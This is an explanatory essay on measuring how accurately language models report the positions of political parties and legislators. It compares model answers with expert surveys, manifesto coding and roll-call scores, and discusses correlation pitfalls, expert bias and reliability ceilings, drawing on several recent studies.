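# Using expert surveys, manifesto coding and roll-call scores to test what AI models know about politics

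## Political knowledge tests and the datasets used to mark them

Political knowledge tests measure how accurately language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, report where parties and politicians stand. A researcher asks a model how far left the French Socialists are, or how conservative a particular United States senator is, and compares the answer with a published figure. Most of these figures come from political scientists, who had been collecting them for decades before language models existed to study elections, coalitions and legislatures. Their sources are surveys in which country specialists rate parties, election programmes that trained coders have split up and sorted by topic, and statistical analysis of legislators' recorded votes. A test's reference dataset is the one whose values are treated as correct.

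Attia and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that voters and journalists already ask chatbots where parties stand, so any errors reach the public. Political scientists would like to use models to produce party positions cheaply and in bulk, because the human methods are slow and expensive. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* that researchers who do this still validate their estimates against the Chapel Hill survey. But the survey, like the other reference datasets, is itself an estimate, so a model's answer that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

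### What a knowledge test asks

Much research on models and politics measures which way the models lean rather than what they know. Chen (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, and compared their votes with those of the parties. This test has no right answers, so a model that votes like a left-wing party shows a leaning rather than an error. If Chen had instead asked the models how the Dutch Labour Party voted on each Dutch motion, the test would have measured knowledge, with the parliamentary records as the answer key.

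In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate testing what a model knows about politics from measuring its political leaning. They test models for the German public sector on the official answers that parties gave to a voting-advice questionnaire. They avoid measuring leaning because the results shift with the prompt's wording, its language, and the assumptions a researcher needs in order to credit a model with a political position at all. *MÖVE* (2026), the longer paper on the same benchmark, explains that the model has to classify how each party would respond to a proposition, without being given a voter to impersonate. This removes the need for assumptions about the model's own position, but it doesn't obviously solve the problems of wording and language, since a factual question can be badly worded too.

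Knowledge tests differ in what information they give the model. In a recall task, the model receives only the actor's name and must answer from what it learned in training. For example, Attia and Chudziak name a Japanese or South Korean party and ask how much weight it gives an issue, without supplying documents or web search. In a reading task, the model receives a text and must estimate its author's position. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, gave three models the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election and asked how supportive each sentence was of environmental protection and of climate policy.

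A wrong answer in a recall task first suggests that the model never learned the information or cannot retrieve it, while an error in a reading task suggests that it misinterpreted the text it was given. But models may also draw on recalled knowledge in a reading task. Corti and Siraj put a line above each batch of sentences with the party's acronym, country and parliamentary group, and told the models not to use it. It is hard to know whether the models complied, and the two researchers plan to repeat the scoring without the line.

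### From politics to numbers

In an expert survey, specialists rate the parties of a country they know on fixed scales, and the published score is usually the average. The general ideological scale in the *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020) runs from 0 (extreme left) through 5 (centre) to 10 (extreme right). A second scale covers only economics, with parties that want government to play an active role in the economy on the left and those that want a reduced role on the right. The 2024 wave gathered answers from 609 political scientists on 279 parties in 31 countries, but the median number of experts per party in the Chapel Hill series is 12, according to *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025). In 2019, the scores for Cyprus and Luxembourg rested on two completed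 questionnaires each. The experts may draw on anything they know about a party, including its record in office, and don't have to read its manifesto.

Manifesto coding, by contrast, uses only the text. The Manifesto Project, which began in 1979 as a group of European political scientists, has coded more than 5,000 election programmes. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002) sets out the procedure. A coder first divides the programme into quasi-sentences, each containing exactly one political idea. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces", for example, contains two quasi-sentences. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, such as "Law and Order" or "Welfare State Expansion", or marks it uncodable. The project publishes the percentage of the programme that falls in each category. Dividing the text and assigning categories both require judgement, and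 coders make mistakes in both.

Roll-call scaling needs only a list of who voted which way, so it requires no raters or coders. The best-known scores are DW-NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s for the United States Congress and which the website Voteview publishes. In *Spatial Models of Parliamentary Voting*, Poole describes each legislator as a point on a map and each vote as a pair of points, one for the consequences of Yea and one for the consequences of Nay. Legislators tend to vote for the nearer of the two. The software looks for the arrangement of points that best fits the votes cast. Voteview's *About the project* explains that members with similar voting records end up close together. The calculation does not use the content of the bills. Researchers interpret the map afterwards, and through most of American history they recognise its main dimension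 as liberal against conservative.

Expert surveys, manifesto coding and roll-call scores describe different actors. The Chapel Hill expert survey's questions on European integration are about the party leadership. A party convention usually approves the manifesto, and Volkens considers it a strength that the document represents the whole party rather than one faction. A roll-call score describes one legislator. A researcher who asks a model about "the party" and marks the answer against any of these has therefore chosen what "the party" means.

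### Position, salience and the RILE score

An actor's position on an issue is the side it takes and how far it goes. Salience is the weight the actor gives the issue, whichever side it takes. The Chapel Hill survey measures the two separately. Experts rate a party leadership's position on European integration from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour), and rate the subject's importance in the party's public stance from 0 to 10. Separate measures are useful because a party can talk at length about a policy in order to reject it. In Corti and Siraj's manifestos, parties friendlier to environmental protection tended to give it more space, but on climate change the models' scores for support and for attention were nearly unrelated.

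Manifesto coding blurs the distinction between salience and stance by design. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) traces the scheme to saliency theory, which holds that parties rarely contradict one another outright and compete by stressing the issues on which voters trust them most. If that is right, counting statements is a reasonable way to find out where a party stands. Attia and Chudziak accordingly treat the published percentages as measures of salience, not stance. That is a little too strict for the scheme as a whole, since many categories have a direction built in. *Multilingual estimation of political-party positioning* (Nikolaev, Ceron and Padó, 2023) notes that a statement enters "Freedom and Human Rights" only if it is favourable, and that some categories come in opposed pairs, such as "Military: positive" and "Military: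 negative".

The project's left-right score, known as RILE, relies on this built-in direction. It treats 13 categories as right-wing, among them free enterprise, law and order, and traditional morality, and 13 as left-wing, among them market regulation, nationalisation, peace and welfare expansion. With R for the number of right-coded statements, L for the left-coded ones and N for all statements in the programme, the formula is:

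RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

A programme of 1,000 statements, of which 250 are right-coded and 180 left-coded, would score 100 × (250 − 180) / 1,000, or +7. The scale runs in theory from −100 to +100, but Lowe and colleagues report that real programmes mostly fall between about −50 and +50, so +7 is slightly right of centre.

The other 570 statements also affect the score, because they count in the denominator. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a programme with 200 statements, 100 of them right-coded and none left-coded, which scores 50. If the party adds 50 statements on subjects that are neither left nor right, the score drops to 40, and the party appears to have moved towards the centre even though its positions haven't changed. Programmes with different content can also get the same score. One with 70 right-coded statements, no left-coded ones and 930 others would score +7 too.

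Other formulas separate these cases. Kim and Fording divide by R + L instead of N, which gives about +16 for the mixed programme and +100 for the one-sided one. Lowe and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the ratio of right to left statements, with a half added to each count so that the logarithm is defined even when a count is zero. That scale has no end points, and each further statement on one side changes the score less the more statements the party has already made on that side. All three formulas use the same coded statements, so a model could look better or worse at knowing a party's position depending on which formula is applied after the coding is finished.

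The choice of categories also has odd consequences. One example in Volkens's handbook is a short passage on foreign policy with seven quasi-sentences: an opening promise of new initiatives, then pledges to promote peace, ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles, discuss the removal of nuclear bases, increase development aid and protect refugees. Six fall in categories that RILE counts as left, but the pledge on refugees goes under "Freedom and Human Rights", which RILE counts as right. The passage therefore scores 100 × (1 − 6) / 7, or about −71, although most readers would probably have expected −100.

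### Reliability, validity and correlation

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree, and validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The refugee pledge shows why a dataset needs both. If ten coders who know the handbook all filed it under "Freedom and Human Rights", the coding would be reliable, but their agreement would not show that protecting refugees is a right-wing promise. In an expert survey, the spread of ratings around the average gives some indication of reliability, and it also limits how closely any model can be expected to match that average. It gives much less indication of validity, because experts can agree and still be wrong.

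Researchers most often report the match between a model and a reference dataset as a Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. With x for the reference values, y for the model's answers, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The formula uses only each value's distance from its own average, relative to the spread of the set. It throws away the level, and it throws away how far apart the values are in absolute terms. Four invented parties on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right) show how much can go missing:

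| Party | Reference value | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| C | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| D | 7 | 8 | +1 |

The reference values average 4 and the model's answers average 6.5. The products of the deviations sum to 10, and the squared deviations sum to 20 and 5. The square root of 20 × 5 is also 10, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though every answer is wrong. The model has placed a far-left party in the exact centre and a centrist party well to the right, and it has compressed a range of six points into three. Its answers would be useful to someone who only wants to know which of two parties is further left, but they would mislead a voter who asks about party A alone.

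Corti and Siraj could match 25 parties to the 2024 Chapel Hill survey. For these parties, the average of their three models' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.86 on environmental protection and 0.82 on climate change. But on a common scale from 0 to 5, the models placed the parties 0.74 points greener than the experts did on the first issue and 0.83 points greener on the second. On climate change, the models' rating was within one standard deviation of the experts' average for only 39% of the parties for which this could be checked. Corti and Siraj had decided to report the average signed difference, the average size of the error and the rank order alongside the correlation, because correlation alone does not show a constant offset.

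### Why nobody can look up the true position

Some political facts are on record, such as how a senator voted on a particular bill or what a party's manifesto promised about pensions. A political position has to be inferred from facts like these. Benoit and colleagues say it cannot be observed, because they want to measure the positions that motivate party leaders when they govern, oppose or bargain over a coalition, and these "exist only in the minds of politicians". What politicians say and do in public may be strategic. An expert average and a model's answer are therefore both estimates of a hidden quantity.

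They argue that two estimates of the same hidden quantity should be related, so a high correlation between model and experts counts in favour of both. They add that a researcher can find out whether the model is biased relative to the experts, but never relative to the truth. This seems right, but two estimates can also agree because they share an error. If newspapers habitually describe a party as more extreme than its leaders are, experts who read the newspapers and models trained on them will err in the same direction, and the correlation will still be very high.

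When model and reference disagree, there are three possible explanations, and more than one can hold at once:

- The model is wrong. It never learned the party's position, or it misread the text, or it misused the scale.
- The reference dataset is wrong. Experts can misjudge a party, coders can misfile a statement, and a statistical model of voting can misplace a legislator.
- Both are right about different things. One may describe what a party promises and the other what it does, or one its position and the other the salience of the issue.

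Corti and Siraj favour the explanation that their models scored parties as greener than the experts did because manifestos are written to win votes, while experts judge the party's record. That is plausible, but their figures suggest it isn't the full explanation. On environmental protection the offset was 0.48 points for Anthropic's Claude and 0.87 for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. All three models were given the same sentences from the same parties, so the offsets should have been about equal if the gap came only from parties promising more than they deliver. The models also averaged over different amounts of material, since GPT-4o judged about 4% of the sentences to be on topic, against 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. Corti and Siraj concede that their scale lacked a neutral midpoint, which may have pushed all three models' scores upwards. The experts may also have been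 too harsh on some of the parties, which a comparison between one set of models and one survey can't detect.

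## French parties in 2024 against a panel of experts

In *Can ChatGPT accurately identify the position of parties?*, Bol and Bono (2025) put questions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey to ChatGPT and, at the same time, to a panel of French specialists. Both rated the French parties in the context of the 2024 European election. ChatGPT's ratings were generally close to the specialists', especially on the major, much-discussed questions of left and right, European integration and immigration. They were further off on free markets, asylum policy, and urban and rural interests, as well as on how divided each party is and how far it blurs its positions.

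Bol and Bono see ChatGPT as a promising source that researchers should use with caution. It costs next to nothing, requires no technical skill and is available at any time, whereas the Chapel Hill survey appears only every few years. It will also rate parties too new for any survey to have covered. I think this last advantage is weaker than it looks, because a new party has left little text for a model to learn from.

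The specialists and the model rated the parties at the same time. The specialists' ratings didn't exist when OpenAI trained the model, so it can't have memorised them, although its training data may have included scores from earlier Chapel Hill waves. The timing also reduces the risk that a party changed course between the two sets of ratings, but doesn't remove it, because a model that answers from training data alone has no information about events after those data end.

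Bol and Bono call the weaker estimates less accurate because they are further from the experts' ratings. How much this counts against ChatGPT depends on how experts arrive at their ratings and on what could make a whole panel wrong.

### How the Chapel Hill survey works

The survey team looks for professional researchers who have published on a country's political parties or on European integration there, and leaves out graduate students, party officials and journalists. Most countries have at least a dozen such researchers, according to Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys*. For France, the team got back 13 of 34 questionnaires in 2002 and 9 of 25 in 2006. A country needed four completed questionnaires to enter the dataset, and in 2002 only Estonia fell short, because none of the 12 experts there replied.

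The team contacted more experts in later waves, but a smaller share responded. Bakker and colleagues report that 421 of the 1,803 experts contacted in 2019 completed the survey, a response rate of 23.3%, compared with 42.9% in 2006. The 2024 survey had 609 respondents, about 20 per country, but Rovny and colleagues had to leave out Luxembourg because too few experts answered. Experts on western Europe completed the 2024 questionnaire between 10 October and 20 November, several months after the European election.

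Most questions name the actor (usually the party leadership), the year and the meaning of the end points. All seven points of the scale for European integration have labels. The scale for internal division over Europe runs from 0 (completely united) to 10 (extremely divided), and the 2019 wave had a similar scale for blurring. The team tells experts to skip any party or question they don't know well enough, so fewer of them answer the specialised questions. In 2006 an average of 8.3 experts answered the core questions and 7.2 answered those on particular EU policies.

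For the 2019 wave, the team published each party's average rating and every expert's individual ratings in separate files. A researcher can therefore check whether a model's answer falls within the range of expert ratings, instead of treating the average as the only right answer. ChatGPT's single number comes with no such range. Repeating the question many times would produce a range, but that range would reflect only how consistent the model's answers are.

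### Does ChatGPT miss where experts disagree?

If experts disagree on a question, a mismatch with their average is weak evidence about the model. Hooghe and colleagues calculated the spread of expert ratings for each party and averaged it over 187 parties in the 2006 survey. They report standard deviations with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, so a spread of 0.10 equals one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows their figures beside Bol and Bono's results for the most similar questions.

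| Chapel Hill question | Spread among experts, 2006 | ChatGPT in the French test |
|---|---|---|
| General left-right | 0.10 | Close |
| Position on European integration | 0.14 | Close |
| Internal division over European integration | 0.15 | Weaker on internal division |
| Thirteen policy scales, averaged | 0.15 | Close on immigration, weaker on free markets and urban-rural interests |

This only partly supports the idea that ChatGPT is less accurate where experts disagree. The experts agreed most on general left-right, where ChatGPT also did well. But they disagreed by almost the same amount about a party's position on Europe and its divisions over Europe, and ChatGPT was close on the first and weaker on the second. The policy scales don't settle the question either, because the average combines immigration with markets and urban-rural interests. French specialists in 2024 may also have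 disagreed about different things than European specialists did in 2006.

Other evidence from the surveys fits the idea better. In 2002 the spread was 0.20 on internal division, compared with 0.14 on position. That year the team also asked which of eight European issues divided each party, but dropped the question because the answers were so unreliable. Professors and language models both seem to find it hard to judge a party's internal quarrels from the outside.

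Hooghe and colleagues also found that experts agreed more about a party's position on European integration when the issue was more salient for that party. Where salience was one standard deviation higher, the spread of ratings was 0.027 lower, about a fifth of the average. More dissent inside the party raised the spread. Experts also agreed more about large parties on most of the core questions. The amount of public material is a likely reason that both salience and party size matter, since parties talk more about salient issues and journalists write more about large parties. This gives both experts and models more information to draw on.

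The failure on asylum may be of a different kind. The asylum question in the 2019 questionnaire is about whether the party leadership favours EU authority over asylum policy, not whether it wants to admit more refugees. A party could want to admit very few refugees and still want the EU to manage asylum. A model that rated the party's general attitude to refugees would then be answering the wrong question, even if it rated that attitude accurately.

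### Experts' own politics

Averaging experts' scores cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most of the panel shares. The most obvious possible source of such an error is the experts' own politics. Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver, who ran a separate expert survey in 47 countries, checked whether experts who disliked a party placed it further from the centre than neutral or sympathetic experts did. Hooghe and colleagues report that unsympathetic experts gave significantly more extreme scores to only seven of the 387 parties, all of them populist right or conservative-national.

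Seven in 387 is under 2%, but the comparison works only if a panel contains enough people who don't dislike the party. If nearly every specialist on a radical right party is hostile to it, there is hardly anyone to compare them with, and their bias shifts the panel's average. Using data from the same survey, Curini found ideological bias in almost 16% of the cases he analysed, according to *A global scale of economic left-right party positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2023), an early draft of a study that took a different approach to the problem.

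In the published version, de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, used three invented parties that Chapel Hill surveys had presented in identical words to experts in Europe, the Americas, Australia and Israel. One party wants redistribution and regulation, one wants small government and low taxes, and one favours welfare policies within a market economy. Since the descriptions never change, differences in the ratings must come from the raters. The researchers combined these ratings with those of 434 real parties and fitted the following model:

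Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βᵢXⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is expert i's rating of party j, and Xⱼ is the party's underlying position. The shift αᵢ is positive if the expert generally places parties too far right, and negative if too far left. The stretch βᵢ is above 1 if the expert exaggerates the distances between parties. The last term is leftover error.

Among the 666 experts in the analysis, those further to the right placed parties slightly further to the left. The predicted shift differed by 0.15 between the two ends of the experts' own political spectrum. De la Cerda and colleagues call this small because it is less than 9% of the range of shifts they found. It is also a little under a fifth of the standard deviation of party positions, which was 0.81 on the same scale. The effect on a panel's average should be much smaller, since few panels consist entirely of people from one extreme. If a panel's members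 were on average one standard deviation to the left of other experts, the model would predict a shift of only 0.03 to the right.

The original averages and the corrected positions correlated at 0.992, which is good evidence that the experts' politics do not badly distort how they use the economic scale. It is weaker evidence that they judge every party fairly, because the model gives each expert one shift for all parties and has no separate term for bias against one party. Only French experts rate the National Rally, the main French radical right party. If they all placed it too far to the right, there would be no outside ratings to reveal the error, and it would remain in the corrected position. The study also covers only economics, and hostility to a radical right party seems more likely to affect ratings on immigration or democracy.

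### Reputation, words and deeds

A politically neutral panel can still rate the wrong thing. Ian Budge, a critic of expert surveys, suggested that experts in different places might use different criteria to put parties on a left-right scale, and concluded, "We do not know." The ratings of the three invented parties partly answer this question. Of the 682 experts who rated any of them, only eight put them in the wrong order, so experts do share a basic understanding of economic left and right. But the descriptions of these parties are short and consistent, whereas a real party may promise tax cuts in its manifesto, raise taxes in office, and have a leader who contradicts both on television.

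Hooghe and colleagues don't tell experts how much weight to give speeches, manifestos, votes in parliament and news reports. Their main safeguard is to name the party leadership and the year in the question, but they do this inconsistently. In 2006 they asked about the leadership's position on European integration, but about the party's "overall ideology" on the general left-right scale. An expert on a party whose leader is more moderate than its members could reasonably have had different people in mind for the two answers.

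Small changes in the question can matter too. The Chapel Hill survey asked about giving the European Parliament more powers, while Benoit and Laver's survey asked whether the EU should answer to citizens directly, through institutions such as the Parliament, or indirectly, through national governments. For the 72 western European parties in the comparison, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.87, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unshared. Some of that is random disagreement among experts, but some probably comes from the difference in the questions. A model tested against one survey could therefore lose points for an answer that would be correct under the other.

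It is harder to test whether experts rate parties by reputation. Rovny and colleagues describe continuity as the dominant trend in 25 years of Chapel Hill ratings, with most party families holding rather stable positions on European integration. Parties may really be this stable, but experts who kept repeating what they had long believed about a party would produce the same pattern. However, ratings do sometimes change. The correlation between parties' positions on immigration and on European integration rose from 0.31 in 2014 to 0.51 in 2019. This is hard to explain if experts rate from memory, though the arrival of new parties could account for part of the rise. Ratings could still lag a few years behind a party that has changed.

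I expect the lag to be worse for a language model, because old descriptions of a party stay in its training data next to new ones. For example, classic scholarship on western Europe's radical right described a combination of strict immigration policies and free-market economics, while Rovny and colleagues now place the National Rally's economic positions vaguely on the centre-left. A model that had learned the older description would place the party too far towards free markets. This could be one reason for ChatGPT's weaker results on that question, but we would need party-by-party errors to check.

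### Hindsight

Experts surveyed after an event also know how it turned out. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, makes this argument about the 2025 mass layoffs at United States federal agencies, which the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency coordinated. Political scientists wanted to know whether the layoffs fell mostly on agencies with a liberal reputation. Experts asked afterwards might rate an agency as liberal partly because it had lost staff, which would make the explanation circular.

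Wu's proposed solution is to ask models that their developers released before the layoffs. He paired each of 123 agencies with every other, which gives 7,503 pairs, and asked three models which agency in each pair people perceive as more liberal. Each model judged every pair three times. A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, then turned the choices into scores. The difference between two agencies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the language model picks the first over the second:

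log [P(i over j) / P(j over i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ

With this method, the model never has to produce a number, so it can't misuse a numerical scale. Wu compared the scores with a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. The correlations were 0.90 for Meta's Llama 3.3, 0.82 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.80 for Mistral Small 3. With all three sets of scores, agencies that the model ranked as more liberal were more likely to have had layoffs, even after Wu allowed for budgets and staff numbers.

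The results show that models can reproduce an old survey fairly well, but not that a new survey would have been biased, because Wu didn't run one. To measure the effect of hindsight, the same experts would have to rate the same agencies before and after the layoffs. Wu's argument is plausible without such a test, but the size of the effect is unknown. The models may have a milder version of the same problem, since their training data probably included political attacks on some of the agencies that later lost staff.

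Hindsight could affect party ratings too. The Chapel Hill team ran its 2006 survey in the summer of 2007, so French experts rated the parties of 2006 just after Nicolas Sarkozy had won the presidency. Naming the year in the question clarifies which period to rate, but the experts still know what happened next. Bol and Bono's design is better in this respect because their specialists rated the parties in real time.

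### Errors that experts and models share

The Chapel Hill team responds to all these worries mainly with cross-validation, which means comparing its ratings with other measures of the same thing. Hooghe and colleagues compared four measures of support for European integration across 72 western European parties: the Chapel Hill ratings, Benoit and Laver's ratings, and two scores calculated from positive and negative statements about Europe in coded manifestos. They then estimated a single underlying factor that best accounted for the agreement among the four. The Chapel Hill ratings correlated with this factor at 0.99, Benoit and Laver's at 0.92, and the two manifesto scores at 0.60 and 0.65.

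Hooghe and colleagues conclude that a bias could produce this agreement only if all the measures shared it, which they consider possible but implausible. They add that a third expert survey, which they used for eastern Europe, had few experts in common with theirs, and that the errors left over after removing the factor were only weakly correlated across datasets. They also point to earlier research in which experts' ratings agreed closely with ratings by members of national parliaments and the European Parliament. I find this point the most persuasive, since politicians have knowledge of their parties that doesn't come from newspapers or academic journals.

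The factor analysis is less convincing. The factor correlates at 0.99 with the Chapel Hill ratings, so it is practically the same measure. If two expert panels shared a bias, the factor would absorb it, and the bias would be counted as reliability instead of appearing in the leftover errors. Panels with no members in common can still share a bias, because specialists on the same country read much of the same news and research. The manifesto scores, the only measures here that didn't come from experts, agreed least with the factor. That may well be because many manifestos contain little about Europe, but the analysis can't show it.

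A language model trained on the same news and research can share the bias too, and this raises its score. Suppose that parties' true positions have a variance of 4 and that the experts' shared bias adds a variance of 1, unrelated to the true positions. For simplicity, suppose also that the panel is large enough for random disagreement to average out. Three invented models would then get these correlations:

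| Model | With the true positions | With the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every true position | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Makes independent errors as large as the experts' bias | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Repeats the experts' bias exactly | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The first model makes no mistakes, but its correlation with the experts is only 4 / √(4 × 5), or 0.89, because their scores contain variation that the truth doesn't. The second model's correlation is 4 / √(5 × 5), or 0.80. The third is no closer to the truth than the second, but it correlates perfectly with the experts and so scores higher than the first. This advantage comes only from bias that varies from party to party, since a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

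Whether a shared perception is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Wu asked how people perceive agencies, so a model that reproduced a common misconception about an agency would be giving a correct answer. Bol and Bono want to know where parties stand, so a shared misconception about a party would be an error, but it would raise the model's score.

The experts' individual ratings would allow a partial check. De la Cerda and colleagues had data on the experts' own left-right positions, so a researcher could average the ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning experts separately and see which average ChatGPT matches better. If ChatGPT consistently matched one group, especially on the parties that group dislikes, that would suggest the model had picked up the group's view. The check would miss any mistake that both groups make.

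## Manifestos in 21 languages and the limit on agreement with experts

Even if the experts on a panel shared no bias, their average rating would have been slightly different if the survey team had recruited other people. In Benoit and Laver's expert survey from the early 2000s, the median standard deviation among experts rating the same party was 3.3 points on a 20-point scale. Averaging removes most of this disagreement but not all of it, so even perfectly accurate estimates from a model would not correlate perfectly with the published scores. In a study published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in March 2026, Benoit and colleagues tried to estimate the highest correlation possible.

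### Eighteen scores for each manifesto and issue

Benoit and colleagues collected 235 manifestos in 21 languages from 35 elections between 1989 and 2019. They chose years with an expert survey so they could compare each party's manifesto with an expert average. The averages came from the Chapel Hill survey for 178 manifestos, and from the Benoit-Laver survey or an older one for the other 57. The comparison covered six issues: taxes against public services, social questions such as abortion and gay rights, immigration, European integration, the environment against economic growth, and decentralisation (giving more power to regions and local governments).

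The test used three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main results come from a run in December 2024, so they show what models of that time could do. Each model read each manifesto in the original language and summarized its content on one issue in 300 to 400 words of English. Each model then scored all three summaries, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 7 with a description for every point. On immigration, for example, 1 meant few restrictions and easy routes to citizenship, while 7 meant very little immigration and a focus on deportation. If a summary contained no clear position, the model was supposed to answer "NA".

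Three scorers each rated the same three summaries, giving nine scores per run. The team ran the scoring twice, once without examples and once with three sample summaries and the experts' scores for them, then averaged the 18 scores, leaving out any NAs. The examples made almost no difference, changing the correlation with the experts by 0.01 or less on five of the six issues.

The models did worse when they scored the full text of the manifestos instead of summaries. In a trial on 16 manifestos, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell from 0.79 to 0.52, and Claude answered NA 46% of the time instead of 5%. Gemini's correlation barely changed, but it too gave many more NAs. The team also used agreement with the experts to decide against a separate translation step. Choosing a method because it agrees with the experts will tend to raise its later agreement with them, but probably not by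 much here, since the trial was so small.

About 31% of the scores on immigration and 28% of those on social questions were missing, compared with 8% of those on Europe. GPT-4o's summaries led to the fewest missing scores, because GPT-4o tended to infer a party's view from its general ideology when the manifesto didn't mention the issue. Such a guess may well agree with the experts, who presumably do the same for parties they know less well. But a reading task is supposed to measure what the manifesto says, not what parties of that type usually want.

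Averaging the scores also improved agreement with the experts. On taxes and public services, the individual combinations of summariser and scorer correlated with the experts at 0.82 on average, while the mean of all 18 scores correlated at 0.87. Scores calculated from the Manifesto Project's hand coding of the same documents correlated with the experts at less than 0.6 on that issue.

The results were also fairly stable. An earlier run, in August and September 2024, correlated with the December run at 0.96 or more on four issues, 0.92 on the environment and 0.69 on decentralisation. Benoit and colleagues repeated the work with three models that anyone can download and keep: DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. On the same four issues, these models' scores correlated with the experts' scores at between 0.84 and 0.89. The team also looked for signs that the models had memorised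 expert scores, and found none. The main analysis took three days and cost about $1,100, and they estimate that repeating the expert surveys would cost about $525,000.

### Splitting the expert panel

Benoit and colleagues simulated two expert surveys of the same parties to find out what correlation a model could reasonably reach. They used the Benoit-Laver data because that survey had the most respondents. For each country, they split the experts at random into two groups, averaged each group's ratings of every party, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 1,000 times.

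| Issue | Two half-panels (95% interval) | Models and experts, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.88 (0.85–0.90) | 0.87 |
| Social questions | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.92 |
| Immigration | 0.88 (0.86–0.91) | 0.89 |
| European integration | 0.95 (0.93–0.96) | 0.91 |
| Environment | 0.84 (0.82–0.87) | 0.82 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | 0.49 |

They call the correlations between half-panels, typically around 0.90, an upper bound, and conclude that the models are at or close to it on every issue except decentralisation. On social questions and immigration, the models exceed it by 0.01 in each case, which could easily be chance. The larger problem is that the correlation between two half-panels isn't an upper bound.

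### How high could the correlation go?

The calculation in this part applies textbook formulas to the published figures, and Benoit and colleagues do not make it themselves. Suppose that the experts' average rating of a party, x, is the sum of a stable part t, which a very large panel of such experts would arrive at, and a random error. Suppose that the model's score, y, likewise consists of a stable part s and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of x and y, which equals the covariance of t and s. They do add to the variances:

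r(x, y) = Cov(t, s) / √[Var(x) × Var(y)]

The reliability of x, written Rₓ, is the share of its variance that is stable, Var(t) / Var(x), and the same goes for y. With ρ for the correlation between t and s, the formula becomes:

r(x, y) = ρ × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

This is the attenuation formula. Random error on either side pulls the observed correlation below the correlation between the stable parts.

Two halves of the same panel estimate the same stable part, so ρ is 1, and they have the same reliability R. Their correlation is therefore √(R × R), or R. If the halves correlate at 0.90, each has a reliability of 0.90. A model that tracked the stable part perfectly, with no random error, would have a reliability of 1 and would correlate with either half at √0.90, or about 0.95. The two halves correlate less with each other because both contain random error.

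The published average also uses the whole panel, which is more reliable than half of it. Let V be the variance of the stable part and E the error variance of a half-panel's average. Averaging two halves cuts the error variance to E/2, which gives the Spearman-Brown correction:

R(half) = V / (V + E)

R(full) = V / (V + E/2) = 2 × R(half) / (1 + R(half))

If the half-panel reliability is 0.90, the full panel's reliability is 1.80 / 1.90, or about 0.95. The agreement ceiling, the highest correlation that the experts' random error allows, is the square root of that, about 0.97.

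The right ceiling depends on the size of the panel. Benoit-Laver panels averaged about 25 experts, so half of one is about the size of a typical Chapel Hill panel, which had about 12. Most of the 235 manifestos have Chapel Hill scores, so the ceiling for a half-size panel is probably closer to the right one. The last column below shows the models' correlation divided by each ceiling, which estimates how well the models would have matched a panel with no random error.

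| Issue | Ceiling, half-size panel | Ceiling, full panel | Models against an error-free panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Social questions | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Immigration | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
| European integration | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Environment | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Decentralisation | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.52–0.55 |

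So the models did very well on the first four issues, but they could still have done better. On European integration, where Benoit and colleagues' own limit was already 0.95, a better model or a better source than manifestos could have raised the correlation by 0.06 or more.

The half-panel figures are still a useful human comparison because they show roughly how well one small panel of specialists predicts another's average. On taxes, social questions and immigration, the models predicted the experts' averages about as well as a second panel would have, which is impressive for a method that costs so little.

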